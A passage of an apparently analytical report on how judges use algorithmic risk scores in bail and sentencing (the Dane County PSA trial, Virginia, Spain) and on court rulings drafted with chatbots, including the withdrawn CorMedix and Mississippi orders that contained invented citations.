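| Another charge pending | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misdemeanor conviction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Felony conviction | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conviction for violence | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Missed court date in the past two years | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Older missed court date | No | Yes | No | No |
| Past sentence to jail or prison | No | No | Yes | No |

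Each factor carries a fixed number of points. The maximum totals are 7 for missed court dates, 13 for a new arrest and 7 for a violent one, according to Stanford Law School (2019). Software converts the first two totals into scores from 1 to 6 and the third into a "violence flag", which is either present or absent. Kentucky's version gives risk levels such as low, moderate and high because the state requires them. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibit staff from calculating scores by hand, to avoid mistakes, and require every report to show the person's result on all nine factors.

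A judge with such a report has much of what Hendrickx wants from a technical explanation, without having to write it herself. The defense lawyer can use it too. If the missed court date belongs to another man with the same name, the court can correct the record, which may lower two of the scores. If the defendant missed the date because he was in the hospital, the formula doesn't account for the reason, but the lawyer can tell the judge.

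Judges usually receive a recommendation along with the scores. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a local formula called the Decision Making Framework combined the scores with the county's resources and its tolerance for misconduct. It recommended either cash bail, which the person must deposit to go home, or a signature bond, a signed promise to return. A judge who thought the county tolerated too little misconduct could believe the scores and still reject the recommendation.

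### The trial in Dane County

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County took part in the first randomized trial of how a risk score affects decisions in a working court. In the trial, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered the cases as they arrived. For even-numbered cases, staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history behind them. For odd-numbered cases, the judge got no printout, but staff still calculated the PSA, so the researchers knew what it would have recommended.

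In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The defense lawyer sometimes described the person's job and family, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest. The judge was free to accept, modify or ignore the recommendation, which suggests that overriding it needed no special justification.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data. The percentages below come from counts in a 2024 version of the paper.

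| | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Imposed cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Ordered a signature bond when the PSA recommended it | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Imposed cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendations in 75.5 percent of cases with the printout and 69.9 percent without it, an increase of 5.6 percentage points. The 75.5 percent figure alone would overstate the judge's reliance on the PSA, because the judge usually chose a signature bond and the PSA usually recommended one. If seeing the PSA never moved the judge away from its recommendation, it changed about 19 percent of the decisions in which the two would otherwise have disagreed. That share is uncertain because the true increase could plausibly be between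 about 2 and 10 points.

The judge still rejected almost half of the recommendations for cash bail. The share of people who had to pay bail stayed at about a quarter, so the PSA mainly changed who had to pay.

PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing that shows how a score can have this kind of limited influence. The defendant had three pending misdemeanor cases and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash, and the public defender wanted a signature bond. Asmus, who presided, called it "a close call", ordered a signature bond and said this went along with the PSA. The parties learned that the score supported the outcome, but not why it deserved any weight.

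### Counting errors nobody can see

The selective label problem arises here too, because nobody can see whether a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way to measure the change in unnecessary cash bail without knowing the total. Because printouts were assigned by case number, the groups with and without printouts should contain about the same share of people who would behave on a signature bond. If a larger share of one group receives signature bonds and behaves, a smaller share of that group must have received unnecessary cash bail.

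Imai and colleagues found that 22.4 percent of all defendants received a signature bond and committed a new crime when the judge decided without the PSA, compared with 21.3 percent when the judge had it. The PSA therefore led to about 1.1 fewer mistaken signature bonds per 100 cases. The share who received a signature bond and committed no new crime rose from 52.4 to 53.1 percent, which implies about 0.7 fewer cases of unnecessary cash bail per 100. In total, the judge made about 1.7 fewer errors per 100 cases with the PSA.

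The same calculation gives 0.8 more errors per 100 cases for missed court dates and 2.0 more for violent crimes. Chance could easily produce differences of this size in either direction, and Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the PSA did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. But the interim data can't rule out a useful effect, since a rough 95 percent range for new crimes runs from 9 fewer errors per 100 cases to between 5 and 6 more.

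If the court had followed every PSA recommendation, it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved without it. Accepting every output would have made the car buyers in Mishra and colleagues' experiment more accurate, but it would have made this judge wrong more often. If the court had treated the judge's frequent overrides as stubbornness and pressed the judge to comply, its decisions would probably have been worse.

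This conclusion depends on how bad each mistake is. Ben-Michael and colleagues vary the weight given to unnecessary bail relative to a mistaken release. A county that considered one new crime as bad as ten cases of unnecessary bail could reasonably want stricter recommendations than the judge did.

### What the final report found

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the finished trial, in which seeing the PSA moved decisions modestly toward its recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, the share given a signature bond fell from 58 to 45 percent, and the share given cash bail of $500 or less rose from 19 to 30 percent.

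These changes had no significant effect on later outcomes. In cases with the PSA, 28 percent of defendants committed a new crime, compared with 27 percent in cases without it. Missed court dates, days in jail before trial and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

Danser and colleagues suggest, as one of two tentative explanations, that the PSA was bad at telling high-risk people from low-risk ones in Dane County. People with high scores for missing court dates missed them only a little more often than people with low scores.

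This is a problem for the idea that judges will see a tool's limits once they understand how it works. A judge could learn all nine factors and the points for each without discovering that the scores did little to predict whether defendants in her own county would miss court. She would need to know how often people with each score had missed court there, which a court could print in one line beside the score on the report.

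The other explanation is that bail seldom changes behavior. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5 percent of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on a small cash bail, while the other 95 percent would do the same either way. Even a judge who chose perfectly which defendants should get cash bail could reduce crime only slightly, so the unchanged crime rate doesn't prove that the PSA gave the judge no useful information.

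The judge may also have combined the scores with other considerations. In the interim data, Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that seeing the PSA made decisions more lenient for women at every risk level and stricter for men it rated as risky. Gender is not one of the nine factors in the formula. A complete explanation of the formula would not have helped anyone predict this difference, because it arose from how the judge responded to the scores.

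### One judge and half the cases

Raji and Liu (2025) report in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that only one judge took part in the trial that Imai and colleagues analyzed. But Danser and colleagues refer to "Commissioners", the officials who hold these hearings, in the plural. If most of the decisions came from one person, the override rates reflect that person's habits much more than those of judges in general.

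Raji and Liu also question the effect of showing scores in only half the cases. Because people like to decide consistently, a judge might ignore the scores altogether, or might learn which facts the PSA penalizes and apply that lesson in the cases without a score. Either response would make the two groups of cases look more alike and hide some of the tool's influence. A judge might also stop responding to the scores after seeing too many high ones or watching the tool make mistakes.

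The county has since removed the first complication. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that from January 3, 2020, staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody. Researchers could compare decisions before and after that date, but they would struggle to isolate the effect of the change because the pandemic disrupted courts within months.

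The trial can't show whether a published formula makes a judge use a score better, because everyone who saw the PSA saw the scores, the recommendation and the underlying facts together. No group received only a score, or a score with a secret formula like that of COMPAS. The trial does show that full access to the inputs was not enough to produce a measurable improvement.

### Judges who override well

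Judges can differ in ways that an average doesn't show. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied bail decisions by 62 judges to see what happened when they overrode an algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the three researchers used the random assignment of cases to judges and found that some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations.

To find out why, Angelova and her colleagues collected case-report details that the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation. These details helped predict the better judges' decisions. Those judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address was a poor predictor of misconduct before trial.

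The better judges seem to have used extra information that mattered, while the weaker ones reacted to information that only looked important. This evidence is only suggestive because it covers just 62 judges, and patterns in their decisions can't show what any of them was thinking.

Even if judges must give reasons for overriding a risk score, one written reason isn't enough to tell a good override from a bad one. If a defendant has an out-of-state address, "He lives in another state and may not come back" is a sensible reason, and an appeal court would probably accept it. But a weaker judge could write it in every such case without noticing that it leads her to make worse decisions.

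If judges recorded their reasons in a standard form, a few hundred records might be enough for the court to check how often people with out-of-state addresses failed to appear after other judges released them. If they rarely did, the court could tell all its judges that an out-of-state address is a poor reason to detain someone. The benefit would come from feedback on outcomes rather than from the effort of writing. The court would also need staff to analyze the records, which busy courts may not have.

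### Virginia's sentencing scores

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study, led by Yi-Jen Ho, of more than 50,000 convictions for drug crimes, fraud and larceny. The tool recommended alternatives to incarceration, such as probation, for offenders it rated as low risk. These recommendations made low-risk offenders 16 percent more likely to avoid jail or prison for drug crimes, 11 percent for fraud and 6 percent for larceny. Defendants with such a recommendation also received jail terms almost a month shorter on average.

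Virginia's judges therefore paid attention to the tool but did not follow it automatically. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), as summarized by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that judges often departed from its recommendations. The tool's influence also shrank over time, whereas it should have grown if routine use were increasing automation bias.

The decline has at least two possible explanations. Judges may have learned from experience where the tool goes wrong, which would fit the scholars' claim even though nobody made the judges explain anything. Or they may have tried the tool when it was new and then gone back to sentencing as before. Both would produce more overrides, so sentencing records can't show which explanation is right. Researchers would have to check whether the later overrides were also better.

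Some of the departures look harmful. Stevenson and Doleac found that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges would depart from the recommendation. For most of these characteristics, the departures were associated with more lenient sentences, but Black defendants received longer ones. Ho similarly found that when the tool recommended an alternative to jail, judges were more likely to refuse it to Black offenders. Black offenders received alternatives 6 percent less often than similar white offenders, and their jail terms were a month longer on average. Ho also found that the recommendations reduced the gap between men and women, whereas the PSA seems to have widened it in Dane County.

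Ho concludes that following the tool reduces both incarceration and reoffending. When the tool recommended an alternative to jail and the judge agreed, about 14 percent of offenders committed another crime. When the judge jailed the offender anyway, almost 26 percent did. This comparison alone is weak evidence that the judges were wrong. They may have correctly spotted warning signs that the tool missed, in people who would have reoffended more often whatever the sentence.

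Stevenson and Doleac's simulation supports a more cautious conclusion. They estimated that always following the tool would have shortened sentences and reduced incarceration, but slightly increased reoffending. They assumed that people whom judges had jailed would reoffend at the same rate as released people with the same score. If the judges had noticed real warning signs, the true increase in reoffending would be larger. A legislature could still accept that increase in return for fewer people in prison, which was the tool's purpose.

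Neither Tulane University's account nor the review mentions whether Virginia's judges had to give a reason for departing from a recommendation. The racial pattern is therefore not evidence that requiring reasons fails, or that the lack of such a requirement caused the harm.

### Rare overrides in Spain

Concern about overreliance is greater in Spain, where staff reportedly seldom override the risk tools RisCanvi and VioGén. Prisons in Catalonia use RisCanvi to estimate prisoners' risk, and the police use VioGén to estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner. Most users of these tools are not judges, and they may have less time, independence or confidence in their own view than judges do.

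A low override rate doesn't prove that people defer to the tool. In Dane County, the judge agreed with the PSA in about 70 percent of cases without seeing it. If prison staff would reach the same conclusion as the tool in 95 percent of cases on their own, an override rate of 5 percent would involve no deference. Measuring deference requires a comparison group of decisions made without the score, which the Dane County trial had.

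Staff can also influence some tools' scores through the answers they enter. If an officer fills in the questionnaire herself and thinks the result is too low, she can reconsider an ambiguous answer instead of recording a disagreement. The final score would then match her view, and the statistics would not show that she had doubted the first result.

### Modest effects

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the research as a whole that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They cite a meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues (2019) of 22 observational studies, in which courts and agencies that used risk tools locked up fewer people and saw slightly less reoffending. Viljoen and colleagues rated this evidence as weak because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Laboratory studies have also found modest effects. In one bail experiment by Grgić-Hlača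 and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing a machine's advice.

The review also finds no sign that judges use risk scores as a shortcut, and argues that this should ease fears of automation bias. That fairly describes the average judge who is given a risk score, but the override rate alone doesn't show whether judges reject the scores they should.

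Judges may also find risk scores unusually easy to resist. A judge at a bail hearing sees the defendant, hears two lawyers and forms her own opinion before or soon after she sees the score. If a tool summarizes a long file for her, she may have no independent view to compare with the summary. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review covers only risk assessment, and nearly all of its evidence comes from the United States.

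### Skeptical words and cooperative behavior

Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues tested whether people who work in the justice system act on their stated views of algorithms in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (2025). In late 2022, they surveyed 1,019 Americans with experience in the field. Lawyers and law students were the largest group, at 42 percent, and fewer than 3 percent were judges.

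In the first of three experiments, participants read short profiles of eight real defendants from Broward County and estimated how likely each was to commit another felony within two years. They then saw another estimate and could revise their own. Some read that this estimate came from an algorithm, others from a judge with more than ten years' experience, and others from a survey of 286 people like themselves. The estimate was the same for all three groups, so any difference in how people used it had to come from its stated source.

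About 79 percent of participants gave the advice less than half of the weight in their final answer. Participants gave 6 percent more weight to the algorithm than to the experienced judge, and they gave the survey the least. But the algorithm and the judge did not differ significantly on a simpler measure, how close the final answer was to the advice.

When asked to explain themselves, many participants said they were skeptical of algorithms. One distrusted the algorithm because "I have no idea what it's calculating", yet gave its advice slightly more weight than average. Another called algorithms unreliable for human behavior but changed every answer to match the algorithm's. A third wrote that "Algorithms are good" but ignored the advice completely.

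In the other experiments, participants relied on facial recognition software more than on eyewitnesses or anonymous informants when deciding about warrants. For sentencing, they used an algorithm's advice about as much as a judge's, but relied most on prosecutors and experienced probation officers.

Trust and reliance diverged here too, but Kennedy and colleagues measured only how much people used the advice, not whether it made them more accurate. Their sample included about 30 judges, too few to analyze separately.

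The comments still give some reason to doubt that explanations make people more critical. Participants often complained that they did not know what data the algorithm used or how its makers had built it. A clear account of the PSA's nine factors would address much of that complaint. People who distrust a tool because they don't understand it may trust it more once they do, and might then also follow its wrong recommendations more often.

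### Reasons for overriding and reasons for following

Ho recommends that judges pause and reconsider when they depart from a tool's advice. That could make a judge notice that she is about to refuse probation to a Black defendant when she would have granted it to an otherwise identical white defendant. But if she has to pause only before overriding the tool, following it becomes the easier choice.

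Suppose a judge can either follow or override a recommendation, and exactly one of those choices is right. She thinks the recommendation has a probability *q* of being wrong, and a correct decision is worth *V* minutes of work to her. The expected value of overriding is *qV*, and the expected value of following is (1 − *q*)*V*. If she has no duty to give reasons, she overrides when *q* is above 50 percent.

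If an override also costs her *r* minutes of writing, she overrides only when

(2*q* − 1)*V* > *r*

Suppose a judge values a correct decision as much as 100 minutes of her time, and overriding a recommendation requires a written reason that takes 20 minutes. She then overrides only if she thinks the recommendation is more than 60 percent likely to be wrong. If she puts the chance at 55 percent, she follows a recommendation she believes is probably mistaken. If following it also required 20 minutes of writing, she would override whenever she put the chance above 50 percent.

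A duty that covers only overrides therefore removes the overrides the judge is least sure about. This helps if her weaker doubts are usually wrong and does harm if they are usually right. In Dane County, where the judge did better than the PSA, it would probably have led to more unnecessary bail. In Angelova and colleagues' study, it might have restrained judges who overreacted to an out-of-state address, but also discouraged those who had noticed something important. In Virginia, it might have prevented some of the unequal refusals, unless judges found a neutral-sounding reason for them.

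Requiring reasons for both choices avoids the imbalance only if both take similar effort. "I agree with the assessment" takes five seconds to write, while an override seems to call for a proper argument. A better form would have judges answer the same question either way, such as which fact in the file most strongly contradicts their decision. For the man arrested for shoplifting, a judge who followed a recommendation for cash bail would have to mention the hospital stay, and one who overrode it would have to mention the pending charge. This resembles Liu's procedure of having judges argue both sides before deciding.

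CEPEJ's guidelines excuse judges from justifying a decision to override a risk score, while *Loomis* requires judges who use a score to give independent reasons for their decisions. Neither rule came with a test of whether it changed how often judges followed wrong scores.

None of the court studies randomized explanations or reasons, so the case for requiring either still depends on laboratory experiments and on arguments like the one above. A county could run the missing test using the Dane County method and three versions of a form. Some judges would give no reasons, some would give them only for overrides, and some would answer the same question whatever they decided. The county would have to assign the versions by judge rather than by case, because writing reasons in one case might affect how a judge thinks about later ones. It would therefore need many more judges than Dane County had.

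## Judgments written with the help of chatbots

A chatbot has no fixed formula like that of the Public Safety Assessment, which always gives the same scores for the same nine facts. A chatbot's answer can change when someone rewords the question or just asks it again, and its summary of a file can mislead a judge by leaving things out. The parties therefore learn little about a particular answer from a general account of how chatbots work. They would need to see the question, the answer and any documents the judge supplied.

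A few judges have disclosed in the judgment itself that they used a chatbot. Others have admitted their staff's use of one only after somebody found mistakes.

### A dog in a hot car

On September 4, 2023, Niya Ross left her dog in a parked car in Washington, D.C., for about an hour and twenty minutes. It was 98 degrees Fahrenheit, and she had left the windows open a few inches. A trial judge convicted her of animal cruelty, although nobody had measured the temperature inside the car. In *Ross v. United States* (Shanker, Howard and Deahl, 2025), the appeals judges disagreed about whether common sense could substitute for a measurement. The majority overturned the conviction. Judge Joshua Deahl dissented because he thought everyone knows that a dog will suffer in such a car.

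Deahl tested this by asking ChatGPT whether it was harmful to leave a dog in a car under those conditions. He printed the question and the full answer, which began with "Yes". He then asked about an earlier case in which the court had overturned a conviction for leaving a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25 degrees. This time ChatGPT replied that it depended on several factors. Deahl thought both answers matched his own common sense.

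The majority responded with its own experiment, asking ChatGPT what a ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid would have been worth. ChatGPT estimated $3,000 to $5,000, but in another earlier case the court had held that a jury could not simply assume that such a car was worth at least $1,000. A confident answer from ChatGPT was therefore a poor guide to what prosecutors still had to prove.

Deahl reworded the majority's question to ask whether one could say beyond a reasonable doubt that the car was worth more than $1,000. ChatGPT now answered that this was likely but depended on the car's mileage and condition. When he asked about the dog in the same terms, it still answered yes. He also had his three law clerks repeat his original question, and each received a slightly different response that began with "Yes".

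This disclosure is unusually easy to test because the questions are short and need no documents. Readers can also see that Deahl's question left out the shade of a nearby tree and the animal control officer's testimony that Cinnamon "looked fine" after her rescue. The majority relied on both facts, while Deahl thought that the tree gave little shade and that the dog had been rescued before the worst of the heat could affect her. Without the printed question, readers could not have known that ChatGPT had answered a simpler question than the one before the court. But the judges did not identify the version of ChatGPT they used, so a reader who repeats the questions today may be testing a different model.

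Deahl called the exercise "color commentary" and wrote that ChatGPT is not a good proxy for common knowledge, since it can also answer obscure questions, such as which element is forty-first in the periodic table. He appears to have had a firm view before he asked it. Judge John Howard, who wrote separately, praised both colleagues for using the tool to think about the case without delegating the decision to it. He worried more about confidentiality. For example, a judge who uploads the briefs to a public chatbot before the court has announced the panel could reveal that she is on it.

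### Summaries in a tax dispute

A summary is harder to test than an answer about a hot car because most readers never see the documents it summarizes. In *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC*, McNall (2025) granted in part a request for the UK tax authority to give documents to a group of taxpayers, and added a postscript on his use of AI.

McGurk's *Use of AI in the Tribunal* quotes the main passage. McNall had used AI to summarize the documents, treated the summaries as a first draft, and "satisfied" himself that they were accurate. He had not used it for legal research. The tool was Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which British judges can use on a private platform.

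Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling* reports that McNall also said he used AI in this case because he was deciding a procedural question on written submissions alone and did not have to judge whether anyone was honest. According to Burges Salmon's *AI use in the courts*, English judges generally don't have to disclose such preparatory work, but he thought disclosure was appropriate here.

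In a few sentences, McNall covered much of Hendrickx's pragmatic explanation, including the tool, the task, the reason for choosing it and the check. As in the invented tenancy disclosure, the check is the hardest part to verify. An outsider would need both the summaries and the documents.

The taxpayers and the tax authority could do better than an outsider, because they wrote the submissions and would notice if the decision ignored an argument. They might miss a subtler effect. Suppose a taxpayer gives three reasons for wanting a document, and the summary presents two of them as important and mentions the third in passing. The judge then reads the full submission, finds all three reasons and concludes the summary is accurate. He may still give the third reason less weight than if he had read the submission first. Every sentence of his disclosure would be true, and he might not know the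 summary had influenced him.

### A child's therapy in Colombia

In 2023 a Colombian labor judge decided an appeal about an autistic boy's health care. The boy's mother had objected to the fees for his treatment and wanted transport to his therapy sessions. The judge asked ChatGPT legal questions about the health rights of autistic children and copied the questions and answers into the reasons for his ruling.

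Copying out the answers gave readers more to check than McNall's statement did, since any lawyer could compare them with Colombian health law. But it doesn't show that the judge made the comparison himself.

Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (Cortés González, 2024) and considered whether the use of ChatGPT had violated due process. It found no violation, because the judge had not let the chatbot decide the case for him. The printed exchange helped the court examine this, but could not by itself show how much the chatbot's answers had influenced him.

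The court ordered the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), which administers Colombia's courts, to send the ruling to every judicial office. The council did so in September 2024 with *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024) and a plain-language guide. Colombian judges could therefore learn about the risks from a real case, although sending out a guide does not show that they read it or changed how they worked.

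### Two orders withdrawn in the United States

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained invented material. Neither ruling had disclosed the use of AI.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued his opinion on June 30, in an investor lawsuit against CorMedix. Grassley (2025), writing as chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed the errors that the defendants' lawyers had reported. The opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they denied making, quoted passages that were not in the decisions it cited, and got the outcomes of some earlier cases wrong. The lawyers could find such errors by checking the quotations and cited cases, whether or not they suspected AI.

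Neals said in a letter for the Senate that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without authorization or disclosure, which broke the rules of both his chambers and the law school. He said the opinion had been "released in error" and that he withdrew it as soon as his chambers learned of the problem.

On July 20, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools and colleges. Both sides noticed errors in the order, according to Magnolia Tribune's *Motion filed to correct errant federal order blocking Mississippi's anti-DEI law* (2025), and the state asked for a correction two days later. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that the appeals court later found the order had named 11 plaintiffs who were never parties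 to the case, quoted four phrases that are not in the law, and cited declarations by four people who do not appear in the record.

Wingate (2025) told the Senate that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to draw together public information from the case docket. Drafts in his chambers normally went through several reviews, including a citation check, but this one had reached the docket without them. He blamed "a lapse in human oversight" but did not say whether he had read the draft himself.

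| Case | Who used the tool | What the ruling disclosed | What others could test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ross* | Judges, ChatGPT | Questions and answers | The wording of the questions, and the answers |
| *VP Evans* | Judge, Copilot Chat | Tool, task and a statement that he had checked | Whether the decision overlooked an argument |
| Colombian health case | Judge, ChatGPT | Questions and answers | The answers, against Colombian law |
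| CorMedix | Intern, ChatGPT | Nothing | Quotations and case outcomes |
| Mississippi law | Law clerk, Perplexity | Nothing | Parties, quotations, evidence and citations |

These two accounts describe a different problem from a judge trusting a convincing output too much. Neals had forbidden the use of ChatGPT for research, and Wingate's draft skipped the reviews that might have caught its errors. The intern and the clerk may have trusted the tools too much, but the letters are mostly about how the texts were released.

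### What Wingate's explanation left out

Wingate replaced his order on July 23, but the corrected version still cited a case that does not exist. According to Robinson, the news outlet Mississippi Today publicly questioned the citation that month. In August, Wingate issued a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order against the law, which incorporated the corrected order. The false citation came up again when the appeals court heard the case, according to a passage from the court's opinion reprinted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), a partisan commentary.

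Wingate had written his letter to the Senate in the meantime, on October 21, 2025. He had good reason to be careful, because a powerful senator was asking about the order and his answer was likely to become public. He identified the tool, the person who used it, the task and the failed review, but did not mention the nonexistent case. Having to explain his chambers' use of AI did not lead him to correct that error, which a journalist had already pointed out.

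Wingate is only one judge, and he wrote his explanation after the mistakes had been made. In Liu's experiment, judges who gave reasons before deciding behaved differently from those who gave them afterwards, so a duty to explain might have worked better if Wingate had known about it from the start. His letter still shows that a judge can give a fairly full account of using a chatbot without rechecking what it wrote. He could answer the senator's questions from memory and from conversations with his staff, but someone had to look up the false citation to discover the error.

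One of the safeguards Wingate described would have exposed it. His staff now print every cited case from the legal database Westlaw and attach the copies to the final draft, which they could not do for a case that doesn't exist. Wingate wrote that he had introduced the new measures immediately. His staff either did not apply this one to the corrected order or applied it and missed the problem.

On October 22, 2026, the appeals court canceled the injunction and ordered that another judge take over the case. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026) quotes the court calling the first order a "botch job". The court imposed no sanction. Besides its objections about AI, it thought that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents, so the case does not show what consequences a judge would face for invented citations alone.

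The two courts also disagree about the record. Wingate wrote that the docket showed the replacement and that he had removed the flawed order from public view so that nobody would cite it. The appeals judges objected that he had backdated the new order and replaced the old one without explanation. They called themselves "lucky" that the state had attached a copy of the original to a later motion, because otherwise they would have had to assess the errors from other people's descriptions. Cobbe and colleagues' argument for keeping records applies to the judgment itself as well as to the software's logs.

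### Bans, checks and disclosure

The two judges responded with different rules. Neals put in writing his existing verbal ban on generative AI for legal research and drafting, according to FedScoop. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before he sees it, and he also requires the cited cases to be printed.

Wingate's rule depends less on honesty than a ban does. A ban works only if staff obey it, and it gives anyone who breaks it a reason to keep quiet. A second clerk can find a false quotation whether or not the first clerk admits to using AI, and can also catch mistakes that people make without AI. The drawback, as with Hendrickx's proposal, is the extra work.

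A duty to disclose would not necessarily have prevented the CorMedix errors. If Neals had been required to state whether his chambers had used AI, he could have honestly written that they had not, because the intern had not told him. For disclosure to work, interns and clerks would first have to report their use of AI to the judge. *Judges On AI* (Matthewman, 2026), an article by an American judge, discusses how judges should vet their staff's use of AI.

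A duty to disclose every use of AI would probably also produce notices that readers learn to skip. Wingate mentioned that the company behind his citation-checking software had built AI into it, so under this duty each of his judgments would probably carry the same sentence about the software. A duty limited to tools that supply facts, law or text for the judgment would produce fewer of these notices.

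Federal courts had no general duty to disclose AI use when the judges answered the Senate. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described interim guidance it sent to all federal judges and their staff on July 31, 2025, eleven days after Wingate's first order. The guidance recommends that users independently verify everything an AI tool produces, and warns against letting AI decide cases. It recommends only that users consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom.

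In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley calls on the federal judiciary to formally regulate AI use*, Senator Grassley called for formal rules and argued that judges can't excuse errors by blaming staff, any more than a lawyer can blame a paralegal for a bad brief. Others thought Neals had gone too far. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that some judges and law professors saw more to gain from using the technology than from banning it. A year later, Robinson still listed formal rules for judges' chambers as something to watch for.

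Judges may also have a reason to stay silent about using chatbots. In February 2026, appeals judge Edith Jones suggested in a footnote that a trial judge, Xavier Rodriguez, might have used AI improperly in an election case. *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI*, an editorial by Zeller, a company lawyer, argues that the article Jones cited did not support this. If writing publicly about AI in the courts, as Rodriguez has, is enough to attract suspicion, a judge who used a chatbot carefully might reasonably prefer not to mention it.

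### How many judges use AI

Rodriguez also worked on the best recent survey of American judges, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, the team emailed a questionnaire to 502 judges chosen at random from 1,738 federal judges, and 112 answered (22.3 percent). Linna said that, to the team's knowledge, no earlier study of federal judges' AI use had a random sample (Northwestern University, *Federal judges report broad adoption of AI tools*, 2026).

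Of those who answered, 61.6 percent had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4 percent used one weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*. The intern in the CorMedix case used ChatGPT for legal research, a use McNall said he had avoided.

The low response rate makes the 61.6 percent figure, which corresponds to 69 judges, very uncertain. If none of the 390 judges who did not answer had ever used AI, the true share in the sample would be 14 percent, and if all of them had, it would be 91 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but judges who find AI interesting may have been more willing to respond. Only six appeals judges replied, so the survey provides almost no evidence about the courts that review other judges' work.

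Judges can also report only the AI use they know about. In early June 2025, Neals could truthfully have said that he did not allow ChatGPT for research. A few weeks later, an intern's ChatGPT research ended up in one of his opinions. Surveying clerks and interns anonymously would give a better estimate of how much AI-generated text reaches judges.

### Careful judges and disclosed cases

The three judgments with disclosures look much better than the two withdrawn orders, but disclosure may not be the reason. The judges who disclosed were not typical, and they might have been just as careful if they had not disclosed. According to *Joshua Deahl*, an online encyclopedia entry, Deahl later taught one of the first law school courses on AI in judging. Howard was a member of his court's AI task force. McNall had consulted the official guidance and chosen a simple case.

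A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Judges write 1,000 judgments with the help of a chatbot. In 200 of them, the judge checks every citation, and 1 percent of these judgments contain an invented case. Nobody checks the citations in the other 800, and 10 percent of those contain one. The judges who check have little to hide, so they disclose that they used a chatbot in half of their judgments. The others disclose it in 5 percent of theirs.

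| | Judgments | With an invented case | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot disclosed | 140 | 5 | 3.6% |
| Chatbot not disclosed | 860 | 77 | 9.0% |

The disclosed judgments have fewer than half as many errors per case, although disclosure did not make anyone more careful. If the court required disclosure in all 1,000 judgments and the judges kept working as before, 82 judgments would still contain an invented case.

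Publicity around errors distorts the comparison further. The public learned about the chatbots in the CorMedix and Mississippi cases because the rulings contained obvious mistakes. In the example, 783 of the undisclosed judgments contain no invented case, and nobody would have reason to ask how the judges wrote them. A list of known cases would therefore make undisclosed use look worse than it is. It would also miss errors that are harder to spot than a plaintiff who doesn't exist, such as a summary that gives too little weight to an argument.

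Researchers could avoid part of this problem by ignoring what judges say about AI. Most judgments are public, so researchers could check the citations in all of a court's judgments from the year before a disclosure rule and the year after, then compare the change with the change in a similar court without such a rule. If invented cases became rarer only in the court with the rule, that would be evidence that the rule helped. To find out whether judges also caught more omissions, researchers would need the case files and the summaries, which courts would have to save.
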